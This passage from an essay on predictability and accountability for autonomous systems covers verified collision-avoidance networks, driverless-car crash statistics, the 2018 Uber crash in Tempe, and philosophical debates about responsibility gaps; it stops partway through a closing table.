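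A predictable system can still be dangerous. In Bak and Tran's example, the drone will turn into the intruder's path every time the encounter starts in the same way. Even this near-perfect prediction makes the flight safer only if someone acts on it. An operator could do so by using a version of the system that rounds its inputs and flying the drone at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Under generous assumptions, Bak and Tran proved that this version avoids near-collisions at those speeds. They found a near-collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

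Engineers can also build a safe system around a component that nobody can predict. A lift that chose its next floor at random would be frustrating to use, but it need not hurt anyone if it had a speed limiter, an emergency brake and doors that stay shut between floors. The safety engineer has to predict how the brake and doors will behave, but not which floor the lift will choose.

Christensen and colleagues apply a similar idea to simplified versions of ACAS. They run a network on every point of the table, note where it gives the wrong advice, and store the right advice for those points in a small table of corrections. In flight, the system checks for a correction first and uses the network only if there is none. In their best designs, the network gets at least 97% of the points right and the corrections cover the rest. A worse network would need more corrections, and so more memory, but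 the combined system would be no less safe. The guarantee covers only the table's grid points, so the system has to round its measurements to that grid. It also means only that the system agrees with the table, including any bad advice the table contains.

Boniol and colleagues avoid the network by turning each table into a binary decision diagram, which works like a long series of yes-or-no questions and reproduces the table's advice exactly. The five diagrams together take about 12 MB, well under the 120 MB limit that led Julian and colleagues to use a network. The diagrams store only the best advice, not the scores, so they cannot yet handle several intruders at once. For a single intruder, though, the designers could have saved memory without giving up the table's predictability.

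So predictability is a safety property of the system as a whole, but not of every part of it. Engineers must be able to limit the harm the whole system can do, and they can do this even with a component they cannot predict, provided something they can predict constrains that component.

### The same records after an accident

Suppose a drone running the 45 networks hits a light aircraft. If the drone recorded its measurements and previous advice, an investigator can rerun the right network and see what it advised. The safety case then helps narrow down the cause. If a proof had ruled out that advice for that encounter, the investigator should suspect the wrong software version or an error in the proof. If the advice was right for the recorded measurements, the sensors may have been wrong. If nobody had proved anything about such encounters, the investigator can ask why not.

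The unsuccessful tests may be even more useful. Reluplex ran out of time on property 7, so the developers knew they had not ruled out the network advising a strong turn when it shouldn't. Reluplex also found a specific encounter in which property 8 failed. A company that put that network into service without retraining it could hardly claim that the fault was unforeseeable.

Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out in *What's my role?* that a safety case is useful both before and after an accident. Beforehand, it sets out the risks and who is supposed to reduce them. Afterwards, a court can use it to work out where the risk arose, and engineers who worked carefully can use it in their defence. It may also protect the human operator, who otherwise tends to take the blame for a machine's decisions because she was nearest. But Ryan and colleagues add that experts have not yet agreed on what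 counts as good practice in machine learning. Until the aviation standard appears, a court would have to rely more on expert witnesses to decide whether the developers had done enough.

The evidence for safety can also leave out what an investigator most needs. Katz and colleagues explain why it was acceptable for property 2 to fail on 35 networks, but they do not say who decided that it was. This is normal in a research paper, and an engineer checking whether the networks are safe needs only the explanation. After a collision, an investigator would also want to know who made the decision and whether they had the authority to make it.

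## Driverless cars: crash rates and one fatal crash

Katz and colleagues could prove properties of ACAS Xu because a few numbers can describe an encounter between two aircraft. A driverless car senses a street through cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and nobody has a formula for distinguishing a pedestrian from a road sign in that data. Developers therefore depend much more on rate-level prediction. They drive the cars a long way, count the crashes and compare the crash rate with that of human drivers.

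### How many miles are enough?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of causing a death on every mile. The chance that it completes *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*pn*). A long run without deaths is evidence of a low rate because a dangerous car would probably not have managed it. To claim with confidence *C* that the rate is below *p*, the developer needs a distance that a car with rate *p* would complete without a death only with probability 1 − *C*. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 1 − *C* gives

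*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*.

To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, who average 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the human death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover it. Even then, a car exactly as deadly as the average human driver would pass the test one time in 20.

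This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would require the fleet to drive until about 96 people had died. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. The fleet could drive that far in about two months.

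When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles without a death. By the formula, that was only enough to show that the cars were no more than about 210 times as deadly as human drivers. The evidence on injuries is now much better. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering more than 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They found far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on similar roads. Waymo's staff did the study, but the journal's reviewers checked it and the difference is large. The 50 million miles are still less than a fifth of the distance the formula requires for a conclusion about deaths.

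### What a software update does to the evidence

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same for all *n* miles. A software update may change *p*, so strictly speaking the count of miles starts again from zero after each update. If the imaginary fleet of 100 cars gets new software every month, each version drives about 1.8 million miles. A month without deaths would show only that this version is no more than about 150 times as deadly as a human driver.

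In practice, no engineer would discard years of driving data because of a spelling correction on a dashboard. But to keep counting the old miles, the developer has to argue that the update made nothing worse. The old miles cannot support that argument, so the developer has to rely on knowledge of what changed and on tests such as running the new software on recordings of old journeys. Even the same software can have a different crash rate two years later, because people learn how driverless cars behave and adapt to them.

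Test cars also usually carry a human who is ready to take over. When that person intervenes, engineers have to work out what the car would have done otherwise. The number of crashes on the road depends on both the car and its supervisor, so we can learn little from it about the car alone.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph. An operator employed by Uber was sitting at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

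The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists in order the driving system's classifications of the pedestrian and the paths it predicted.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
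|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
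| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The car was also supposed to avoid bicycles, so this error alone need not have killed her. But every time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow it. Although the woman had been crossing the road for several seconds, the software treated her as a series of new objects, and until 1.2 seconds before impact it did not predict that the car would hit any of them.

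The software then registered an emergency and held back the brakes for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms might otherwise have made the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when it began. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

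The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and while the car was moving she spent 34% of the time looking towards where she had put it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time.

### What Uber could have foreseen

Nobody at Uber could reasonably have predicted that sequence of classifications. An image recognition system's output can change abruptly between frames that look identical to a person. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that rates an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one frame, and in the next as 26% likely to be a human and 67% likely to be a road sign. Even an engineer who knew the Tempe software well would have had to run it on that street, in that light, to find out how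 it would classify a woman with a bicycle.

But anyone could have predicted that people would cross the road away from crosswalks. Uber had predicted it, since it trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests, and the fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. The software still could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing in the middle of a block. It could predict such a path only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian while she moved. In the terms used for the fraud filter and the die, Uber had class-level prediction but lacked case-level prediction. It had trained its operators to expect jaywalkers without building that knowledge into the car.

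The operator's inattention was foreseeable too. Psychologists have known for decades that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and that they get worse as it fails less often, an effect called automation complacency. This means that nobody can work out how many hazards the software and the operator will both miss by simply multiplying their separate miss rates. If the software misses one hazard in 10,000 and an attentive operator misses one in 100, multiplying gives one in a million, but the operator becomes less attentive as the software gets better.

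Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Yet supervisors rarely watched recordings from the cameras facing the operators, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. In autumn 2017, Uber had also gone from two people in each car to one, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. It had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

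Uber had removed another safeguard by having the Volvo's own emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was technically reasonable because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse, but separate tests on a closed course also suggested that the standard car would have avoided her or slowed down considerably.

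After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second delay. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and allow for jaywalking. Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the update fixed this fault, but it doesn't show whether the update introduced others. Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop with a 25 mph limit.

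### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. The NTSB investigates to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. In Bovens's terms, the NTSB can question the actor and judge the actor's conduct, but others have to impose any consequences beyond publicity.

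Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The case against the operator depended on whether she could foresee the general kind of failure, not on whether she could have foreseen that the software would mistake a pedestrian for a bicycle. She knew that the car was experimental, that people crossed that road, and that her job was to watch for them. By the same standard, Uber bore considerable responsibility, since it knew everything she knew and also knew how often operators looked at their phones.

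Before the NTSB finished its investigation, the anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, used the crash as an example of a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for an accident and so protects the machine's reputation, despite having had only limited control over the machine. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Within days of the Tempe crash, the local police chief had suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges.

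Elish finds the same pattern in older accidents. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed the operators for shutting off the cooling pumps. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor core, so the operators relied on misleading readings. In aviation, regulations make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft even though the autopilot flies most of the way. An autopilot can meet its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still worked correctly by that standard, and the blame falls on the pilot alone.

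Elish does not think this always happens. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and after months of inquiry, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before newspapers reported the story.

The Tempe operator is a less sympathetic example than the technicians or the staff at Three Mile Island. Nobody gave her false readings, and she could have prevented the death by looking at the road, so it is hard to call the blame she received misplaced. Elish's argument is stronger as a complaint about who escaped blame. Others can be responsible even when an operator is at fault, and Uber had built a system in which one bored person was the only remaining way to stop the car in time.

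Elish also suggests that other drivers can absorb blame. Google attributed nearly all its test cars' accidents to human error, yet unusually many of them were rear-end collisions. The cars may have been driving more cautiously than the people behind them expected. Similarly, in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber's test cars had in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Rear-end collisions are common in ordinary traffic too, so these figures are weak evidence without a comparison. But if Elish is right, the cars were unpredictable to the drivers who most needed to predict them, even when the cars obeyed every rule and did what their engineers intended.

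### Three gaps

Burton and colleagues, who include engineers, a doctor, a lawyer and a philosopher, try to explain why accidents like this are hard to prevent and hard to assign responsibility for. They start with the "semantic gap", the difference between what people want a system to do and what its specification says. Everyone wants a car to drive sensibly in town, but nobody can write down in advance everything this involves. For example, a driver may have to cross a solid line to get around an obstacle, even though the traffic rules forbid it.

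They trace the semantic gap to the unpredictability of the environment and of the system itself, and to the transfer of decisions from people to machines. They argue that the same causes produce the responsibility gap that philosophers worry about, and also a liability gap, in which the victim cannot get compensation for the loss.

The first gap does not always lead to the second. A specification can be incomplete because the world is too complicated, or because the people who wrote it left out something they knew about. Jaywalking in Tempe was left out for the second reason. Burton and colleagues note that negligent ignorance is no excuse, and on that view the omission adds to Uber's responsibility. Their proposal for narrowing the gap would also have helped. They want engineers, lawyers and people who know the streets to go through difficult situations during design and agree on what the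 car should do, and such a team would probably have asked about jaywalkers early.

The liability gap is more convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. Suppose a courier employed by a delivery firm carelessly knocks down a pedestrian in England. The firm has to pay even if it chose and trained him well, because employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. If a delivery robot does the same thing, the firm isn't liable in this way, because in law only a person can commit a wrong. The pedestrian has to show that the firm itself was careless, or sue the manufacturer, which is often difficult. The firm can therefore reduce its legal exposure by switching to a robot, even if the robot is more dangerous than the courier.

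Burton and colleagues would close this gap by treating the robot as an employee, but only to make the firm pay. The law would then favour robots over couriers, or couriers over robots, only if one was safer. Liability would not depend on whether anyone could have predicted the accident, just as it does not now depend on whether the firm could have predicted that its courier would look away at that moment.

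### Sharing out the blame, or assigning it in advance

In August 2025, a Miami jury took a different approach from the Arizona prosecutors. The case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, concerned a 2019 crash in Florida. A man driving a Tesla with Autopilot on dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it, killing a young woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must supervise it at all times. Elon Musk had warned in 2015 that drivers could not yet abdicate responsibility.

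The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The verdict shows that a court can blame an inattentive driver and still hold the manufacturer to account. It did not depend on anyone having foreseen a dropped phone at that junction. It was public knowledge well before the crash that drivers would rely too much on such systems. After a fatal accident in Florida in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers find better ways to detect when a driver stops paying attention. But the two families had to wait six years for a verdict, and the next manufacturer cannot predict its share of the blame from one jury's percentages.

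The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle responsibility before anyone is hurt. A car counts as self-driving only if the government authorises it, and each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. The Act requires safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat (the "user-in-charge") is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

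The Act therefore requires predictability and accountability at different stages. To get authorisation, a company needs evidence about how safely its cars will drive, so the problem of the 275 million miles applies here too. Once authorised, the company is accountable for how the cars drive, even if it could not have foreseen a particular manoeuvre. A regulator can demand information, impose fines, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and it is a crime for the company to give false or misleading safety information. The government still has to set much of the detail in regulations, and in 2025 it expected the full system to be in place in the second half of 2027.

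The immunity also has a limit that would matter in a case like Tempe, where the operator had a fifth of a second's warning. Some cars will be able to signal the user-in-charge to take over, and she becomes responsible for the driving again once the warning period ends. How much blame she could bear depends on how long that period is and whether someone who has been watching a film can make sense of the road in that time.

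## Learning machines and the argument that nobody is responsible

Uber could easily have foreseen that people in Tempe would cross the road away from crosswalks, so it could hardly call such a crash unforeseeable. Some philosophers think that a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory would give its maker a much better excuse. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can predict what such a machine will do, so it is unjust to hold anyone responsible for what it does. This is the main argument for tying predictability to accountability.

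### From a candle to a learning lift

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. The manufacturer describes in a manual what the machine does, and anyone who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the result. A man who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because nobody expects a candle to do that. Sometimes nobody is at fault. A technician steering a vehicle on Mars has to wait 20 minutes for each radio signal to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss.

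Matthias thinks that learning machines turn this exception into a common case. The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. They have enough control only if they can predict what it will do.
3. Neither the makers nor the operators of a learning machine can predict, even in principle, what it will do.
4. So neither the makers nor the operators are responsible for what it does.

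He thinks society cannot avoid the problem by giving up such machines, because fixed programs cannot cope with tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis. He treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, although the argument works much better for some kinds of responsibility than for others.

One of his examples is a system that controls the lifts in an office tower, perhaps 16 lifts for 90 floors. It uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries different ways of dispatching the lifts, measures how long people wait, and keeps doing what works. If a week-long conference opens on the 34th floor, the system learns to park idle lifts there. When the conference ends, it has to adjust again, and it can find a better approach only by trying some that may be worse. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting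 worth a lot of money.

The manufacturer can reply that the system changed its own settings after installation. Matthias would say much the same for the building's owner, who gave no command that stranded anyone. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but the proof allows for mistakes before then, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

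Matthias describes the loss of control as gradual. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find the line that caused a fault. With an expert system, which reasons from stored rules, she no longer decides the order in which the program applies the rules, but she can still read and correct them. A neural network contains no rules to read, so she has to test it from outside. If the network keeps learning while in use, the tests go out of date. In genetic programming, where a computer creates new programs by varying and selecting old ones, she doesn't write the final program.

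### What the lift's maker could predict

The third step is true of predicting individual cases. No engineer could have known that this executive would wait half an hour on that day. Matthias knows that engineers can still predict rates, but he dismisses this in a footnote. He points out that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, errors are still possible, so he thinks the rate doesn't help in deciding who is responsible.

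This argument is too hasty. The manufacturer set the system to minimise overall waiting time. If 1,000 people use the lifts in a day, a half-hour wait for one of them adds only 1.8 seconds to the average. The system will therefore strand one person for half an hour if that saves each of the other 999 two seconds. An engineer can work this out before installing the lifts. She can also prevent it by adding a rule that any call unanswered for five minutes takes priority over whatever the system has learned. She would then control the worst outcome without being able to predict where any lift will go next, just as a brake limits the harm from a lift that picks its floors at random.

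A second example from Matthias counts against his argument even more clearly. A program looks for lung cancer in microscope images, for use in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms as a result. Matthias concludes that the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm, because he did the best he could and everyone knew the program's limits. That may be right, but only because the programmer made a defensible choice. He predicted that false alarms would be common, and he could explain to a patient why he preferred them to missed cancers.

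Matthias also imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a child. Even if nobody at Sony had thought of galloping, everybody knows that a moving object can hit a child, and a speed limit would have worked for any gait.

### Taking a risk that one cannot control

The first two steps are also doubtful, because people often answer for events they could neither control nor predict. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not steer during the seizure or know it would come that afternoon, but she chose to drive knowing that it might come and what it could do. Similarly, if an officer gives a child a gun and the child kills civilians, we blame the officer,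 even though he didn't know whom the child would shoot.

The chapter applies this to people who use autonomous machines. They don't know whether or when an accident will happen, but the kinds of accident are limited, and they know them or ought to. This seems right for a commander who deploys a weapon. It is less convincing for the occupant of a driverless car, whom the chapter also names as an obvious culprit, since the manufacturer knows far more about the car's faults than she does.

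Matthias anticipated this reply. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point". By the same reasoning, the driver with epilepsy is responsible for deciding to drive but not for the swerve. The distinction is real, since two people with epilepsy who take the same risk make equally bad decisions even if only one has a seizure and injures someone. Philosophers disagree about whether the one who causes the injury is more to blame. But the cyclist still has someone to blame, and Matthias's argument was supposed to show that he would have nobody.

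The reply works only when the risk was wrong to take. If the manufacturer tested its lifts thoroughly, warned its customers and capped the waiting time, and a passenger still came to harm in some unlikely way, nobody seems to be at fault. The philosophers Simpson and Müller accept this result. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates that as long as it keeps the risks low and shares them fairly.

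Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable care for a machine whose behaviour emerges from the work of several companies. Simpson and Müller want the risk to be as low as is technically feasible, which leaves engineers to judge other engineers. Courts used to let doctors judge other doctors in medical negligence cases, but have been moving away from this because professional opinion can be biased or too conservative. This is a good reason not to let the industry set its own standard. But once there is a fair standard, a company that has met it has a real excuse, as does a bridge builder who has met the standard for bridges.

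Employers, parents and animal keepers also answer for behaviour they cannot predict, though in different ways. An employer may have to pay for harm caused by a carefully chosen courier. A father whose small son breaks a neighbour's window with a stone apologises and pays for the glass, but we blame him only if he should have been watching. If a dog that has never bitten anyone bites the postman, its owner is expected to explain what happened. None of these people foresaw the particular act, but they know roughly how couriers, children and dogs behave. People may not yet have that knowledge about a new kind of machine.

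### Four gaps instead of one

These examples show that "responsibility" can mean taking the blame, giving an explanation or paying for the damage. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility and describe a different gap in each.

Matthias's gap is the first, a gap in *culpability*, or blameworthiness for wrongdoing. AI makes it harder to foresee and prevent harm, so more people have a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about this gap because people who can count on an excuse have less reason to be careful, victims may find it harder to get compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat. But they deny that the gap is new or that learning machines are its only cause, since the problem of many hands is much older.

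The second gap is in *moral accountability*, the ordinary duty to explain one's reasons to other people. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to tell her patient why she reached her diagnosis. The third is in *public accountability*, which Bovens describes as the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a forum. When a welfare office automates its decisions, discretion passes from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts whom claimants cannot meet. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not disclose why the benefit systems they ran for American states had failed.

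The fourth gap is in *active responsibility*, the duty to prevent harm. A manager may believe that the side effects of her company's product are not her concern. Soldiers may know the law of war but lack the training to use a new weapon lawfully, or the confidence to resist a superior who wants it used a certain way.

Only the first gap is mainly about prediction. The welfare contractor may know exactly what its software will do and still refuse to explain it. The manager could predict the harm if she thought it was her job to try. Better prediction and software that explains its own outputs would therefore both leave much of the problem unsolved, because the people in charge may still not know or care what they are supposed to do about those outputs.

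Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to address all four gaps through "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. The version they adopt has two conditions. *Tracking* requires that the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons of the people who matter. The lift system fails this test, because the owner presumably cares whether someone is stuck for half an hour and the system responds only to the total. *Tracing* requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person understands what the system can and cannot do, knows that others may hold her to account, and is able to fulfil that role.

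Neither condition requires anyone to predict individual outputs. A driverless car in its own lane, with signs it can read, might satisfy both, but a system that rewrites itself in ways nobody can check might satisfy neither, and on this view people should not use it where it can do harm. Class-level prediction therefore becomes a design requirement. Matthias asks who is responsible after an unpredictable machine has caused harm, whereas Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want to ensure beforehand that someone will be. Their approach is more useful, but if a company ignores their advice, it gives the victim only a good reason to blame the company.

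### Owing someone an answer

A person can owe an explanation without being to blame. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that philosophers have concentrated on the person who acts and neglected the person affected, who may demand reasons. Suppose a judge keeps a man in prison for longer because a program rated him likely to reoffend, and she cannot say how the program arrived at its rating. She does not fully know what she is doing, since Aristotle counted not knowing one's instrument as a form of ignorance. She also fails the prisoner, who is entitled to a reason.

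For Coeckelbergh, technical explainability is only a means to this end. The judge, not the program, has to explain the decision to the prisoner, so the program has to be clear enough for her to do that. She has to pick out what the prisoner needs to know but does not have to list every cause, because nobody does that when explaining a decision. Coeckelbergh suggests that developers ask the people affected what they need to know. He worries most about systems that act too fast for anyone to ask questions in time, such as high-frequency trading and some military systems, and thinks society should consider whether to allow that much automation there.

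How much detail people can demand depends on what is at stake. The executive would probably be satisfied to hear that the system learns by trial and error and that the owner has now limited the waiting time, but telling the prisoner that the program is right about most people would not be enough. Explaining the result to either of them doesn't require anyone to have predicted it. The judge needs to understand the rating when she relies on it, whether or not it surprised her.

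Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and argues that people can owe an answer even for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver said this was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, we would find him callous. The child's parents may ask him what happened and whether he was careful, and he owes them a reply, even if he can only say that he did his best.

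Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*. People are answerable for a harm, even if they were not at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Under strict liability, proving that she took care does not help a defendant. Someone who is strictly answerable can escape blame that way, but she still has to give an explanation.

The argument relies on a point from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason still applies after we fail to act on it. If a mother has good reason to take her children to the beach and can't manage it today, she should take them tomorrow, or at least apologize. The driver had a reason not to hit anyone, and since it is too late for that, he should do the next best thing, which includes facing the parents. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of how we judge the driver, but admits that it is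 not conclusive. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees, because the accident does not reflect on the driver's judgement and gives him no reason to drive differently tomorrow. But even those who agree with Shoemaker can accept that the driver should talk to the parents, and an inquiry into an accident has to begin with someone who is obliged to talk.

When Kiener applies the idea to AI, he finds too many responsible people instead of too few. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would cause a crash alone, but together they do. Carol and Dan both have to answer for the crash, as do any testers, designers and regulators who contributed, and none of them is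 less responsible because others are responsible too.

It is impractical to question everyone who contributed, but unfair to pick out a few of them arbitrarily. Kiener suggests that someone can solve this problem by volunteering, which gives the others a fair reason to turn to that person first. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act is more dependable because it does not require a volunteer.

Kiener's view also separates accountability from safety. In another of his examples, Dan's settings make the car accelerate and crash. If they had not, a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same. Kiener holds that only Dan is answerable for the crash, because Carol's fault never took effect, but a safety engineer would want to repair both faults equally urgently.

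A driver can be strictly answerable for a harm he did not predict, but only if he had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Lorry drivers have that obligation because everyone knows that lorries hit people. It is hard to see how anyone could be obliged to guard against a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly concedes that a responsibility gap may remain when the consequences are truly unforeseeable. So Matthias may be right about machines that do harm in entirely new ways, but such machines are much rarer than machines whose next move nobody can predict.

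### A gap that better prediction would not close

Kiener argues that having nobody to blame does not by itself leave a responsibility gap. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, and we don't call that a gap, because we don't need anyone to be. He challenges defenders of the gap to explain what we would need blame for if everyone involved already had to explain themselves to the victims. One possible answer is that some people will explain themselves and change nothing. Kiener would allow blame if the explanations revealed a fault, but someone would have to be willing and able to look for it.

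Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues for a different kind of responsibility gap. He imagines an assistant that tells its user in Amsterdam that a film starts at 8 pm, when that is the starting time in Hong Kong. A friend who made this mistake would owe her, and not just people in general, an apology or an excuse. The chatbot can print an apology, but it cannot be responsible in our ordinary sense. Löhr thinks its owner cannot simply take its place, because we can't make sense of such a conversation without treating the chatbot as the speaker. He concludes that either chatbots do not really speak or we have to broaden our idea of responsibility.

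If this is a gap, it has little to do with prediction, because it would exist even if the company knew every sentence the assistant was going to produce. Löhr may also be too quick to rule out holding the owner responsible. When a recorded voice at a station announces the wrong platform, passengers complain to the railway without wondering whether the loudspeaker has made them a promise.

### Anger at machines, and experiments on blame

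People get angry at machines, and Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, asks whether they should. He follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who based responsibility on feelings such as resentment and gratitude, which respond to the goodwill or ill will that others show us. You resent a fellow passenger who smirks and pours coffee over you, but you excuse him if turbulence made him spill it. We exempt small children in a different way, because they are not yet the right kind of agent to resent.

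Tollon argues that current AI systems are exempt from blame as the children are, and more completely. They have no character to despise, make no judgements they could regret, and cannot weigh other people's interests against their own. Being furious with a phone is therefore understandable but misplaced. He concludes that AI systems threaten our practices of holding each other responsible without undermining them. His argument rules out blaming the machine but doesn't identify anyone else to blame, so Matthias could accept all of it. Matthias's later paper, *From coder to creator* (2009), proposed criteria under which a machine could bear purely legal responsibility, which would not require it to deserve anyone's anger.

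Psychologists have run experiments on whom people blame (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado; Lima and colleagues; Kneer and colleagues). Participants typically read about an incident and then judge the people and machines involved. Such experiments can show whether people blame a company less when it could not have foreseen the harm, but not whether they should, because many people can be wrong about blame in the same way. Newspaper readers in 1979 had every reason to think that the operators at Three Mile Island were at fault, because the readers had not heard about the missing water gauge. People who know an outcome also tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee, which is a serious weakness when they are judging what someone could have foreseen.

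A survey measures the anger that people feel, not whether that anger is fitting. Even Tollon separates the two, so the experiments may carry less weight than they seem to for a follower of Strawson, who looks for responsibility in what people actually feel and do. Knowing whom people tend to blame is still useful, if only because juries consist of such people and companies may try to direct the blame elsewhere.

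### Which kinds of responsibility need prediction

Different kinds of responsibility require different kinds of prediction, and some require none.

| Kind of responsibility | What the person must have been able to predict |
|---|---|
| Knowingly bringing about a particular result | That result, in that case |
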